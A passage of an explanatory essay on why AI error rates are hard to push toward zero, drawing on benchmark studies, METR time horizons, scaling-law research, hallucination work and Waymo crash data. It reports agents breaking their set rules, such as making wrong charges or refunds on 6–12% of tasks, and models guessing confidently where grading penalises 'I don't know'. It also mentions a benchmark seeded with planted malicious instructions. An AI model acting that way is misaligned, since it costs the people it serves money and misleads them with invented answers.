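These error rates are probably higher than the same models' rates on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble. Five earlier models tried each original question four times, and the question could enter the exam only if at least one of those 20 attempts was wrong. A question that every model gets wrong 1% of the time would have only an 18% chance of passing that filter. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam may also contain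 fewer questions that are hard specifically for OpenAI's models, which took the top two places for single attempts.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that assesses reliability, the probability of working without failure in future use under stated conditions. *Humanity's First Exam* is closer to a search for faults. A company that wants to know its own error rate should instead test the questions its users ask, with the same wording and in the same proportions. Zhao notes that such a test may reveal fewer new faults but gives better evidence about reliability in use.

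People can make mistakes even on questions that are easy for them. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8%, lower than the leading models' scores on the full set. That average covers single attempts, so it doesn't show whether a person would do better than Astra over 16 answers.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Since 58% of the prompts contain an image, an image prompt was at least about twice as likely as a text prompt to get a wrong answer. A company that uses AI only for text would therefore care about a different error rate from one that uses it to read photographs.

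Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A likely reason is that more reasoning about a sign doesn't help much if the model has misread it.

The exam is also too small to measure very low error rates. With 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of four or five percentage points. Even if a model got every family right, the rule of three would only put its failure rate on families of this kind below about 2%. *Humanity's First Exam* used about 3,300 attempts per model, while Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that it takes ten million to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

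### How much errors cluster elsewhere

Errors cluster to different degrees on different tests. The table compares Astra's result with results on two benchmarks described in *AI's Reliability Gap*. In τ-bench Banking, agents answer a financial company's customers by searching 698 documents and using software tools. TaxBench uses tasks from real tax work. The third column shows what the model would score if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

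| Test and model | Right in one attempt | Right every time, predicted | Right every time, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra (16 answers) | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| τ-bench Banking, GPT-5.5 (4 attempts) | 37% | 2% | 21% |
| TaxBench, GPT-5.5 Pro (5 attempts) | 78% | 29% | 29% |

GPT-5.5 failed most of the time on the banking test, but when it handled a request correctly once, it could usually do so again. A bank could in principle find out which requests the model handles well and give it only those.

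The TaxBench result looks much worse for anyone hoping to do that, since it suggests that a failure could come on any task, but the reported 29% may not have been measured. It matches the prediction almost exactly, which would require every tax task to be about equally hard for the model, and that is unlikely. TaxBench may have calculated the 29% from the 78%, in which case the figure is not evidence about whether failures cluster.

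### Rephrased requests and broken tools

Repeating the same prompt tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues separate four:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness** is whether it still works when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
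- **Safety** is how often it breaks the rules set for it, and how bad the consequences are.

The tests used two benchmarks and covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second benchmark, a version of τ-bench, has 26 tasks in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers, for example by changing bookings and paying refunds.

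Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each request, and data with renamed fields or changed formats. In another set of runs, they made tools fail with a 20% probability, for example by timing out. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Consistency of outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all or none succeed, 0.36 if one or four succeed, and 0.04 if two or three succeed.

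| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

A task that the agent always fails gets full marks, because the formula measures consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that succeeded four times in five on every task would score only 0.36. An agent that was equally likely to succeed or fail on each attempt would average 0.2, because some tasks would have the same outcome four or five times by chance.

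Outcomes make up a third of the overall consistency score. The rest depends on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in repeated runs, but in a different order.

### What improved and what did not

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks may be easier to do consistently because they are more structured, but don't rule out other causes.

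Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Agents got better at reporting higher confidence for successes than for failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

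The newest models also broke fewer rules. But according to *AI's Reliability Gap*, GPT-5.5 still committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models, including those that could solve most tasks. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to wording. An agent might carry out "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Newer models were only modestly better at handling changes in wording. This is a practical problem because a company can standardise its data formats but can't make its customers phrase their requests the same way.

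Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation is the formula, which gives a weak model a perfect consistency score on hard tasks it fails every time, but gives a stronger model that solves them half the time a score close to zero.

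Later models still make many errors on practical tasks. ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests agents on everyday work such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, in a workspace full of emails, receipts and outdated records. In *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best of 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. That figure isn't comparable with the violation rates on τ-bench, partly because some ShellBench tasks contain planted malicious instructions.

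### Limits and objections

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and other software might change the results. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The language model used to judge safety can also make mistakes.

The researchers set the models' "temperature" to zero where they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. The answers still varied, because small differences in how computers round and group calculations can change a word, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Companies often use higher temperatures, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones in the study.

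Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, so reliability need not be measured separately. For consistency of outcomes, this is true of agents with near-perfect accuracy, but not of agents that still fail many tasks. Under the formula, an agent with 99% accuracy must have a consistency score of at least 0.96, however its errors are distributed. At 80% accuracy, the score can be anything from 0.36 to 1.

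The objection is weaker for the other kinds of reliability. An agent could get every task right when requests are worded one way and still fail when a customer words them differently. Even if an agent makes very few errors, those few could be disastrous.

Another objection is that some kinds of reliability aren't always desirable. Someone who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same idea ten times. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for creative work and suggest leaving out the score for taking similar steps each time. But an auditor would want an agent to process every invoice the same way, because varying procedures are harder to check.

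### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in answer keys make it hard to measure low error rates. If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model would score 98%, and a model with a true error rate of 1% would score about 97%. Halving that model's true error rate would reduce its apparent error rate by only about a sixth, from 3% to 2.5%.

Errors in an answer key can also make a model look better than it is. Once a model scores 97%, developers may assume that the other 3% reflects mistakes in the key and stop looking at those questions. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, by Vendrow and colleagues, found that widespread errors in answer keys were hiding real failures. It proposes "platinum benchmarks", which people check carefully to remove wrong answers and ambiguous questions.

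An expert checking an answer key can start with the questions where the model and the key disagree. If the model scores 97% on 1,000 questions, there are only 30 of these. Reviewing them would correct most of the unfair marks against the model, but it would miss any question on which the model and the key make the same mistake.

τ-bench is an extreme case. Another group of researchers found flaws in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 flaws caused a correct agent to be marked wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks.

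Removing the flawed tasks from the full set raised accuracy and improved calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the right answer five times and is marked wrong each time still counts as consistent.

Errors in the answer key have a larger effect on scores that require every answer to be right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one wrong answer in the key would lower a perfect model's single-attempt score by about 0.2 percentage points but its family score by 0.7, because the model would lose the whole family. A quarter of the model's answers in that family would be marked wrong, close to the 29% estimated for the families Astra failed. The same pattern would appear if Astra kept misreading one picture in a family, so readers can't distinguish the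 two explanations from the scores alone. The human raters' answers make errors in the key unlikely for the original questions.

### How long a task can be

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks.

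A 50% success rate is enough for some work, such as a programming task where tests will catch a bad result, but much too low for unattended payments. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take to do it.

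The chance of success then halves with every additional 27 hours of task length. For a task of t hours, the chance is 0.5^(t/27). The task length that gives a success rate s is t = 27 × ln(s) / ln(0.5).

| Success rate | Longest task under constant hazard |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, because a 27-hour task is like 69 tasks of 23 minutes in a row. If each has a 99% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all 69 is about 50%.

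METR's estimates of 80% horizons suggest that the constant-hazard model is too optimistic about high success rates. In METR's first study, in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the constant-hazard model would predict 19 minutes for the latter. For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with a prediction of 93 minutes.

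Part of the gap for Opus 4.5 may be chance, because METR's uncertainty range for its 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, a constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, close to the measured 27 minutes.

One would expect a gap in this direction if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent may lack some knowledge needed for a ten-minute task but find a ten-hour task routine. Such an agent fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant hazard would predict, so it reaches a high success rate only on much shorter tasks.

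The choice of statistical model matters even more at 99%. Under constant hazard, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, and extending that curve through the two measured points for Opus 4.5 gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need hundreds of short tasks with almost no flaws, since flaws in even 1% of the tasks could keep a perfect agent from scoring above 99%. The 23-minute estimate for the newest models is therefore rough, and the true figure could be much lower.

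Experiments that vary the length of a single kind of task don't support a constant error rate either, but they differ on whether the rate rises or falls. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, the models made more errors per turn as the task went on. In APIFlow-Bench, GPT-5.5 completed about twice as many long chains as a constant error rate would predict.

A third test, LOCA-Bench, varied how much material an agent had to work through. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material (a token is a word or part of one), but only 14.7% with 256,000. If the failure rate per token had been constant, it would have completed 27% with 256,000. Long tasks usually involve a lot of material, though more material isn't quite the same as a longer task.

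Companies have let most agents do only short stretches of work on their own. A February 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, cited in the same essay, found that 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error.

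## Why each further reduction costs more

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would have to get 99.9% right to be as likely to complete a hundred steps without an error as it now is to complete ten. Engineers commonly believe that each additional nine is harder to gain than it looks. They disagree about how much harder, and the answer depends heavily on the task.

### Two versions of the claim

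Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called such work a "march of nines" and said "every single nine is the same amount of work". By this account, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and reaching 99% takes as much work again.

Kelly, writing in The Technium, attributes the equal-work version to "workplace folklore" and adds that some technologists say each nine can take ten times as much time and money as the last. If so, each nine takes more time and money than all the earlier ones combined.

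Even if each additional nine costs the same, the cost per percentage point rises tenfold each time, because each nine adds a tenth as many points as the one before. The table is based on an assumed cost of $9 million for going from 90% to 99%.

| Improvement | Points gained | Cost per point if every nine costs the same | Cost per point if each nine costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 9 | $1 million | $1 million |
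| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.09 | $100 million | $10 billion |

The company with the unattended payment system could decide when to stop reducing errors by comparing what each reduction costs with what it saves. At an error rate of 2%, it lost $200,000 a month. Suppose each tenfold cut in the error rate costs $1 million. The first cut, to 0.2%, saves $180,000 a month and pays for itself in under six months. The second, to 0.02%, saves only $18,000 a month and takes more than four and a half years to pay for itself. If the second cut cost $10 million, it would take 46 years.

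Equal work per nine is more encouraging for long jobs, because each equal amount of work would multiply the length of job an agent can do alone by about ten. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, accepts that each nine takes equal work and uses the formula for successes in a row to calculate how often a person must check an agent. To keep a 90% chance of no errors between checks, the person must check every 10 steps if the agent gets 99% of steps right, and every 105 steps if it gets 99.9% right. The paper concludes that checks become rarer only slowly as agents improve, but by that formula they become ten times rarer with each nine.

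Neither version of the claim comes from measurement. Karpathy was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in about five years, a tenfold difference in the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that software engineers also began by counting defects and only later developed models of how reliability grows.

Kelly argues that more of the same work never adds another nine of reliability. A web host that wants to go from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime needs new backup systems, new monitoring and a new way to organise its staff. This is plausible, but it doesn't predict whether the new methods should cost the same as the old ones or ten times as much. Models of learning give more exact predictions.

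### The long tail

Some situations are far more common than others. Suppose an AI system faces a million kinds of situation, and the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. The most common kind then makes up 7% of all cases, and the rarest comes up once in about 14 million cases.

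The share of cases that the first k kinds cover is proportional to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k, which is roughly ln(k) + 0.577. For all million kinds, the sum is 14.39. It reaches half of that, about 7.2, after only about 750 kinds, so those 750 kinds cover about half of all cases.

The last column of the table below uses a model from *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026). In the model, cases arrive at random, and the learner masters each kind of situation the first time it appears. A kind with probability p has a (1 − p)^D chance of not appearing in D cases, so the expected share of cases that the learner still can't handle is the sum of p(1 − p)^D over all kinds.

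| Share of cases handled | Kinds needed, most common first | Random cases needed to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 237,000 | 2.2 million |
| 99% | 866,000 | 18 million |
| 99.9% | 986,000 | 42 million |

A team that wrote a separate rule for each kind of case would need 750 rules to cover half the cases, another 236,000 to reach 90%, and a further 629,000 to reach 99%. Reaching 99.9% would take only 120,000 more, because few kinds would be left. If every rule took the same effort, this last step would take less work than either reaching 90% or going from 90% to 99%.

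In practice, the team first has to discover that a rare situation exists. The 866,000th most common situation comes up about once in 12 million cases. Similarly, Kelly says that designers of systems with more than five nines have to prepare for events that nobody has ever seen.

In Novikov's model, Karpathy's version of the claim holds if all million kinds of situation are equally common, because each nine then takes another 2.3 million cases. If their frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, each nine takes more cases than the last: 16 million to go from 90% to 99%, 24 million for the next nine and 27 million for the one after that. The number levels off at about 33 million cases per nine because there are only finitely many kinds of situation.

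If the list never ends, the number of cases needed for each further nine keeps growing. Novikov proves that when frequency falls as 1/rank^(1+β), for any β above zero, the share of unmastered cases falls in proportion to D^(−β/(1+β)), where D is the total number of cases seen. With frequencies of 1/rank², the exponent is one half, and each nine takes 100 times as many cases in total as the one before. Even if frequencies fall much faster with rank, each nine in an endless list of this type still takes more than ten times as many cases as the last.

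Rare situations may also do more harm when they occur. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) treats how often a feature appears separately from how much it adds to the error. Suppose frequency falls as 1/rank², but rarer situations do more damage each time, so their contribution to total harm falls only as 1/rank^1.5. The exponent then drops from a half to a quarter, and a tenfold cut in harm takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

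These models assume that experience with one kind of situation never helps with another. Novikov acknowledges this limit, and Patel raised an objection based on it with Karpathy. Developers of driverless cars spent years teaching them to perceive the world and cope with slightly unfamiliar scenes, such as someone waving traffic down another road. General AI models already have much of that ability, so adapting one to a new job might be more like moving a working driverless car to a new city.

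If each lesson covered a hundred similar situations, the million kinds would shrink to 10,000 groups. If each group's frequency were proportional to 1/rank, the learner would need about 150,000 cases to handle 99% of new ones, instead of 18 million. Karpathy replied that it was unclear how much general models provide without extra work, and that they still had many gaps.

### How fast errors fall with more data

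Developers rarely have a list of the situations their system will face, but they can train it on increasingly large datasets and plot how the error falls. The error often roughly follows a power law, D^(−a), where D is the amount of data and the exponent a measures how steeply the error falls.

To cut the error tenfold, D^a has to grow tenfold, so the amount of data, D, has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a). Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data.

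| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

An exponent of 1 matches the version of the claim in which each nine takes ten times as much as the last. Most measured exponents are far lower. Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on progressively larger data sets in an early study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but they measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent for translation was 0.128, which implies that one more nine would take about 65 million times as much data.

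Later studies of other kinds of data have also found low exponents. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) compared nine methods on eight large data sets and found exponents of about 0.16 for predicting cooking times and 0.18 for weather and map routing. For delivery times it was 0.0055, so a hundredfold increase in data would cut the error by at most 2.5%. For models trained on satellite images, *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.03, after excluding failed training runs.

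These exponents describe only the error that more data can remove. Hestness and colleagues note that error curves eventually level off above zero. One reason is that some inputs are ambiguous. Many of the studies also measure something other than the share of wrong answers, such as how far a predicted delivery time is from the actual one.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports, from 130 experiments at Apple, that the negative logarithm of a language model's accuracy (its share of right answers) falls as a power law in the computation used to train it. Near 100% accuracy, that logarithm almost equals the error rate (at 99% accuracy it is 0.01005, and the error rate is 0.01), so the formula predicts that the error rate there also falls roughly as a power law.

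The experiments can't confirm that prediction, because the formula's forecasts for larger models were off by about two percentage points on average. Forecasts that accurate can distinguish 70% from 80%, but not 99% from 99.9%. The basic formula also assumes that perfect accuracy is possible, but errors in the answer key can make it impossible.

Researchers disagree about whether better design can make the learning curve steeper. Hestness and colleagues found that improved models made fewer errors at every amount of data but had the same exponent. The tabular study likewise found that different methods had similar exponents on most data sets. Novikov goes further and argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the situations the learner meets, and less on the learner.

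Better design can still help a lot when the exponent stays the same. If the exponent is 0.1, a redesign that halves the error reduces it as much as collecting 1,024 times the data would.

There is also evidence that redesigning a system can change the exponent. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a new design raised the exponent for the computation used in making recommendations by a factor of 1.8. If an exponent rose from 0.1 to 0.18, one more nine would require about 360,000 times the resources instead of 10 billion times. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), exponents can depend on how developers prepare the data and train the model, and the power law may sometimes be an artefact of how researchers fit the curve. An exponent measured on one system is therefore not a reliable guide to the resources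 another will need.

A power law can also look like equal work per nine to people inside the industry, because their computing power has been growing quickly. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites an estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, including gains from more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022. At that pace, a developer with an exponent of 0.5 for computing power would gain a nine every two years, and one with an exponent of 0.1 would do so every ten years. The time per nine would stay constant only while that growth continued, and the essay predicts that shortages of finance and electricity will slow it.

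### Invented facts

Language models also make errors because some facts follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, and a language model accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements in the test. If the model can do no better than a coin toss on some type of fact, it misjudges half the statements, so nearly everything it generates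 of that type will be wrong.

A model can learn to spell because words follow patterns that recur constantly, but a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday. If the training text never mentions the date, the right answer looks no more plausible than the 364 wrong ones.

Researchers can estimate the number of such gaps by counting the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others were probably rare enough to be missed. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has just finished this training should make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This is another example of the long tail, since any text a developer adds will mostly repeat facts already in the training text.

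The result applies to "base" models, which have only learned to imitate text. Such errors aren't inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a false birthday. Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80 out of 100 questions without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 20 and scores 80. The other guesses, gets two right by luck and scores 82, but also gives 18 wrong answers. A developer who chooses by score will choose the model that guesses.

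Tests could discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. With a nine-point deduction, a guess would raise a model's score on average only if it had more than a 90% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few separate tests for invented facts won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

This explanation covers only some errors. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The right answer is one, and the model didn't lack a fact, because the word was in the question. They attribute this type of error to a model that represents the problem badly.

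### Mixed causes and repairs that backfire

When errors have several causes, fixing one of them helps less than it seems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. If developers eliminated all of those errors, 27% would remain, an improvement of little more than half a nine. They would then have to work on a different problem, probably with different tools. For example, access to a reference book would help an AI system answer questions about birthdays but not count letters.

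Repairs can also cause new errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks. Each repair removes a fifth of the remaining errors but adds an average of 0.2 new errors per 10,000 tasks. Eleven repairs bring the total below ten, so the system gains one nine. It can never gain another nine this way, because as the total approaches one error in 10,000, each repair adds almost as many errors as it removes.

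Forgetting has the same effect in Novikov's model. If a learner has a 99% chance of mastering an unfamiliar situation each time it comes up, and a 1% chance of forgetting a familiar one, it levels off at 99% however long it practises. To get past that limit, the developer has to make the system forget less.

There is some evidence that AI models lose abilities as they improve. Krajewski and colleagues note that when OpenAI studied its GPT-4 models, performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the overall trend was smooth. A customer who needs the model to solve one of those problems would see a new failure in a model that was better on average.

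The work can also change. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a possible game of "whack-a-mole" in which a company's procedures change before expensive training on the old ones has paid off. After a new tax rule takes effect, for example, the payment system could get thousands of payments wrong that would have been correct the day before.

### Where the last errors went quickly

In some tasks, errors have fallen to almost nothing without this long effort. Arithmetic is the clearest example. A learner who knows the single-digit multiplication table and a method for carrying can multiply any two ten-digit numbers, even though there are about 81 quintillion such pairs, far too many to memorise. The same method works for rare and common cases, so there is no long tail of rare cases to learn separately.

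An AI model that can use a calculator doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Its remaining errors come from copying a number wrongly or misunderstanding the question, such as multiplying when it should divide. A calculator makes the sums on an invoice reliable, but it doesn't help the model judge whether the invoice is genuine.

Machine-checked proofs are reliable because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A model can therefore make many failed attempts and submit only one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail drops tenfold with about every ten attempts, so each further tenfold reduction takes about the same amount of computing. However, the checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one the mathematician meant to prove.

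Extra attempts help only with problems the model can sometimes solve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's attempts was right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error that further training couldn't remove nearly vanished with about 100 attempts per problem. On the harder MATH problems, much of it remained after 10,000 attempts.

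Learners also improve faster when they can choose their own examples. Suppose a program has to learn the amount above which a company requires a second signature on payments, and knows only that it is between zero and $1 million. If the program can ask about any amount, it can start with $500,000 and halve the range with each question. Ten questions narrow the range to less than $1,000, and about three more make it ten times narrower.

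If the program has to learn from whatever payments come in, and they are spread evenly over the range, it needs about 2,000 of them to narrow the range to $1,000 and 20,000 to narrow it to $100. Each nine then takes ten times as many payments as the last, although the task is the same. Novikov likewise notes that choosing the examples can turn a power law into an exponential curve, in which each nine takes the same number of examples.

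Software has some of these advantages, since programs can be run and tested automatically, and AI models have improved at it quickly. The longest 50% time horizon that METR reported rose from 59 minutes in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, the chance of failing a one-hour task fell from 51% to 2.5%, or about one nine every 15 months. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, each nine required roughly a 20-fold increase. That is far less than the 720-fold increase implied by even the steepest data curve that Hestness and colleagues measured.

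That comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime and the constant-hazard model is probably too optimistic about short tasks. But the improvement is large enough to show that curves measured on translation or satellite images are a poor guide to progress in software.

*AI's Reliability Gap* argues that such progress won't carry over to most office work. Much of the recent improvement has come from training models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and from giving them more computing time to answer. The essay cites research showing that these methods work well in maths and programming but bring little benefit in other knowledge-heavy fields. It accepts that this could change as AI companies build realistic practice environments for tasks such as financial modelling, but notes that many office tasks have no single right answer to check against.

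Most jobs contain both kinds of task, so a developer can often add a nine of reliability with less work by dividing the job than by improving the whole system. In the payment system, an ordinary program can add up the invoice, check that the bank account number is valid and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. The AI model then handles only the parts that no fixed rule covers, such as an unusual contract or a supplier that has changed its name. Its remaining errors will be in the long tail, so further training and testing should focus there.

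## Driverless cars as a test of the claim

Waymo's driverless taxis have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same city streets. Yet in November 2026 the company recalled its whole fleet because the cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. Both facts are relevant to whether the last errors are the hardest to remove.

### From a demonstration to a taxi service

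*Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) is an interview that covers the early history. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, came to the field through the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest that the US military's research agency held in a fake city on an abandoned air base. In 2009 he was one of about a dozen people who started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016.

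Karpathy told Patel that a Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. But the public couldn't hail a driverless Waymo until 2020, and then only in Phoenix, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. One perfect drive was not strong evidence that the car was reliable, since a car that makes a serious mistake on one drive in ten will still give a perfect drive 90% of the time.

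Dolgov says that with current AI "you can have a great demo, like almost out of the box", but that "the really hard problems are in that remaining 0.0001%". Taken literally, that is one case in a million, which corresponds to six nines of reliability. Dolgov didn't specify miles, trips or decisions, so the number is probably a figure of speech. He implies that a demonstration is a small part of the work but doesn't say how small.

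Driving more miles is a slow way to meet rare situations, so Waymo also takes unusual events from the road and creates thousands of variations of each in simulation. By August 2024 its cars had driven more than 15 million miles without a human driver, and tens of billions in simulation. Like the program in the earlier example that asked about payment limits, Waymo can choose what its system practises. The method works only if the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones, and Dolgov calls building such a simulator a very hard problem in itself.

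### Crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. Its figures imply about 182 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers, and three with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58. That is 95% fewer of these serious crashes, but because there were only three, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

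Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo has 0.67. The human rate is already more than five nines per mile. Waymo's 82% reduction adds about three quarters of a nine, and a 95% reduction is 1.3 nines.

The table shows injury crashes for the six types that human drivers would have had most often.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
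| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

A peer-reviewed Waymo paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, had found the same 96% reduction at intersections after 56.7 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types examined.

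Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the crash reports that all operators of automated cars must file with the US government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the reverse. Waymo therefore has limited ability to prevent these crashes by improving its own driving.

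The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the miles have added up. Jang cites an early study that put it at 80% after 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported 82% after 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. If the crash rate had fallen as a power law with an exponent of 0.5, 38 times as much driving would have cut it about sixfold.

This is weak support for the claim that the last errors are hard to remove. Each figure includes all the earlier miles, the first study used a different human benchmark, and Waymo expanded into new cities during this period. Other people's mistakes also caused many of the remaining crashes, which would keep the rate up even if Waymo's own errors had fallen steeply.

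### The human benchmark

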